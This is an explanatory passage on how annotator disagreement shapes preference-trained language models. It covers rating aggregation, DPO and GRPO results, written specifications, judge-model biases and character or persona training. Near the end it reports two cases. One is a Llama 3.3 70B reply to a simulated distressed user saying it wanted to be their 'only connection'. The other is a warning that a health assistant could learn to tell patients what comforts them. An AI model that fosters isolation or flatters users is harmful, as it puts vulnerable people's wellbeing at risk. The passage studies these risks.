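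These differences carried over into the trained models. Models trained on ratings from liberal and White participants had the higher emotional awareness scores mentioned earlier, and models trained on women's ratings had the lower toxicity scores. The team used equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on one quality did not significantly change the group difference on the other.

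The study doesn't show that some groups' feedback makes better models. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and its scores matched two experts' 85% of the time on a sample of 50. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might get lower scores from GPT-4o-mini and still seem more emotionally aware to Black users. The study didn't have each group evaluate the model trained on its own ratings.

The way the team prepared the ratings had larger effects.

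| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First person's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one per answer, so extra data probably explains little of the advantage over majority voting. An average also preserves some of the dissent, since one "strongly agree" moves it. The unanimous set did badly partly because people had disagreed about most of the answers, which left the set small. The team made the coarser scales by merging points on the five-point scale and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version, so people who used a two-point scale from the start might have answered differently.

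With training on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO lowered toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. DPO lowered toxicity more, by 0.243, when it used toxicity ratings alone. The two methods needed differently formatted data, so the differences between their results may reflect the data format as well as the algorithm.

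The study's labels cost about $6,000, or $1.10 each time someone rated an answer on all five qualities. Asking everyone to repeat their ratings would have doubled the total. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that linking polarised ratings to particular groups typically takes no more than 20 annotators per item. At $1.10 each, 20 people rating each of the first study's 1,761 answers would have cost about $39,000. Saravanan and colleagues suggest a cheaper plan, with repeat ratings on only a small subset and ordinary labels on the rest.

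### Replacing annotators with a text

Developers can avoid disagreement among annotators by writing down how the model should behave and having a language model apply that description. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes how Anthropic did this for Claude's character. Researchers write a trait, and the model generates questions relevant to it, answers them and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Amanda Askell, who worked on the method, says it uses no human data. People still shape the result, because Anthropic says researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

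OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which it updated with Claude Opus 4.5. These documents make a developer's intentions public, so outsiders can distinguish a deliberate choice from a failure of training. That is harder to do from thousands of labels by contractors who each had their own idea of "helpful". But Lambert points out that outsiders don't know how much effort developers put into making models follow these documents.

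A text also needs interpretation. If it requires a helpful answer, a judge model must interpret "helpful", just as an annotator would. A single judge usually applies one reading, which hides the ambiguity. Two rules can also conflict, as the stress test of OpenAI's specification showed. Judge models can be inconsistent too. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges in 2023. Their own annotators preferred the second answer 5 percentage points more often than the first, and even that gap may have arisen because stronger models wrote more of the second answers.

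Specifications work best on questions the developer has the authority to decide, such as whether a model should help someone make a weapon. On matters of taste, they replace many people's preferences with those of a few employees, so the labels agree more even though users still disagree.

### One character or several

A developer can settle disagreements about manner by letting users choose, which avoids having to infer what group each user belongs to. This suits the most common dispute in the preference datasets, which was over length. Lambert's example of character training suggests that manner can vary while the rules stay fixed. Researchers trained several personalities into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and asked each where to buy steroids, and each refused in its own style.

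The simplest way to select a character is to ask for it in the prompt, though fine-tuning produces a more robust one. Researchers can also find a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, and add a multiple of it while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. One set of weights could therefore serve users who want different personalities.

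The leading developers' documents mostly describe a default character. Anthropic wrote that it wanted Claude 3 to have traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, and its newer constitution describes Claude's traits and values in detail. Users who want a different manner usually have to describe it in a prompt. In mid-2026, Lambert found that public research had barely explored character training, including how much it worsens a model in other respects and how much users like the results.

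Offering a single character makes the most sense when an answer affects people other than the user, because a user's taste doesn't justify relaxing a rule that protects someone else. Offering several makes more sense when the choice affects only the user. Even then, some users will have no settled preference and may pick whichever character is listed first.

Learning a character from each user's ratings is riskier than letting users choose one. People may reward agreement, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. A test of Llama 3.3 70B showed a more extreme danger. When a simulated user in distress asked for it to be just the two of them forever, the model replied that it wanted to be their "only connection". The model had drifted from its usual character during a long conversation,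 and limiting the drift in its activations produced a reply that warned against isolation. Personalisation didn't cause the drift, but a reward learned from that user's ratings might have favoured the original reply.
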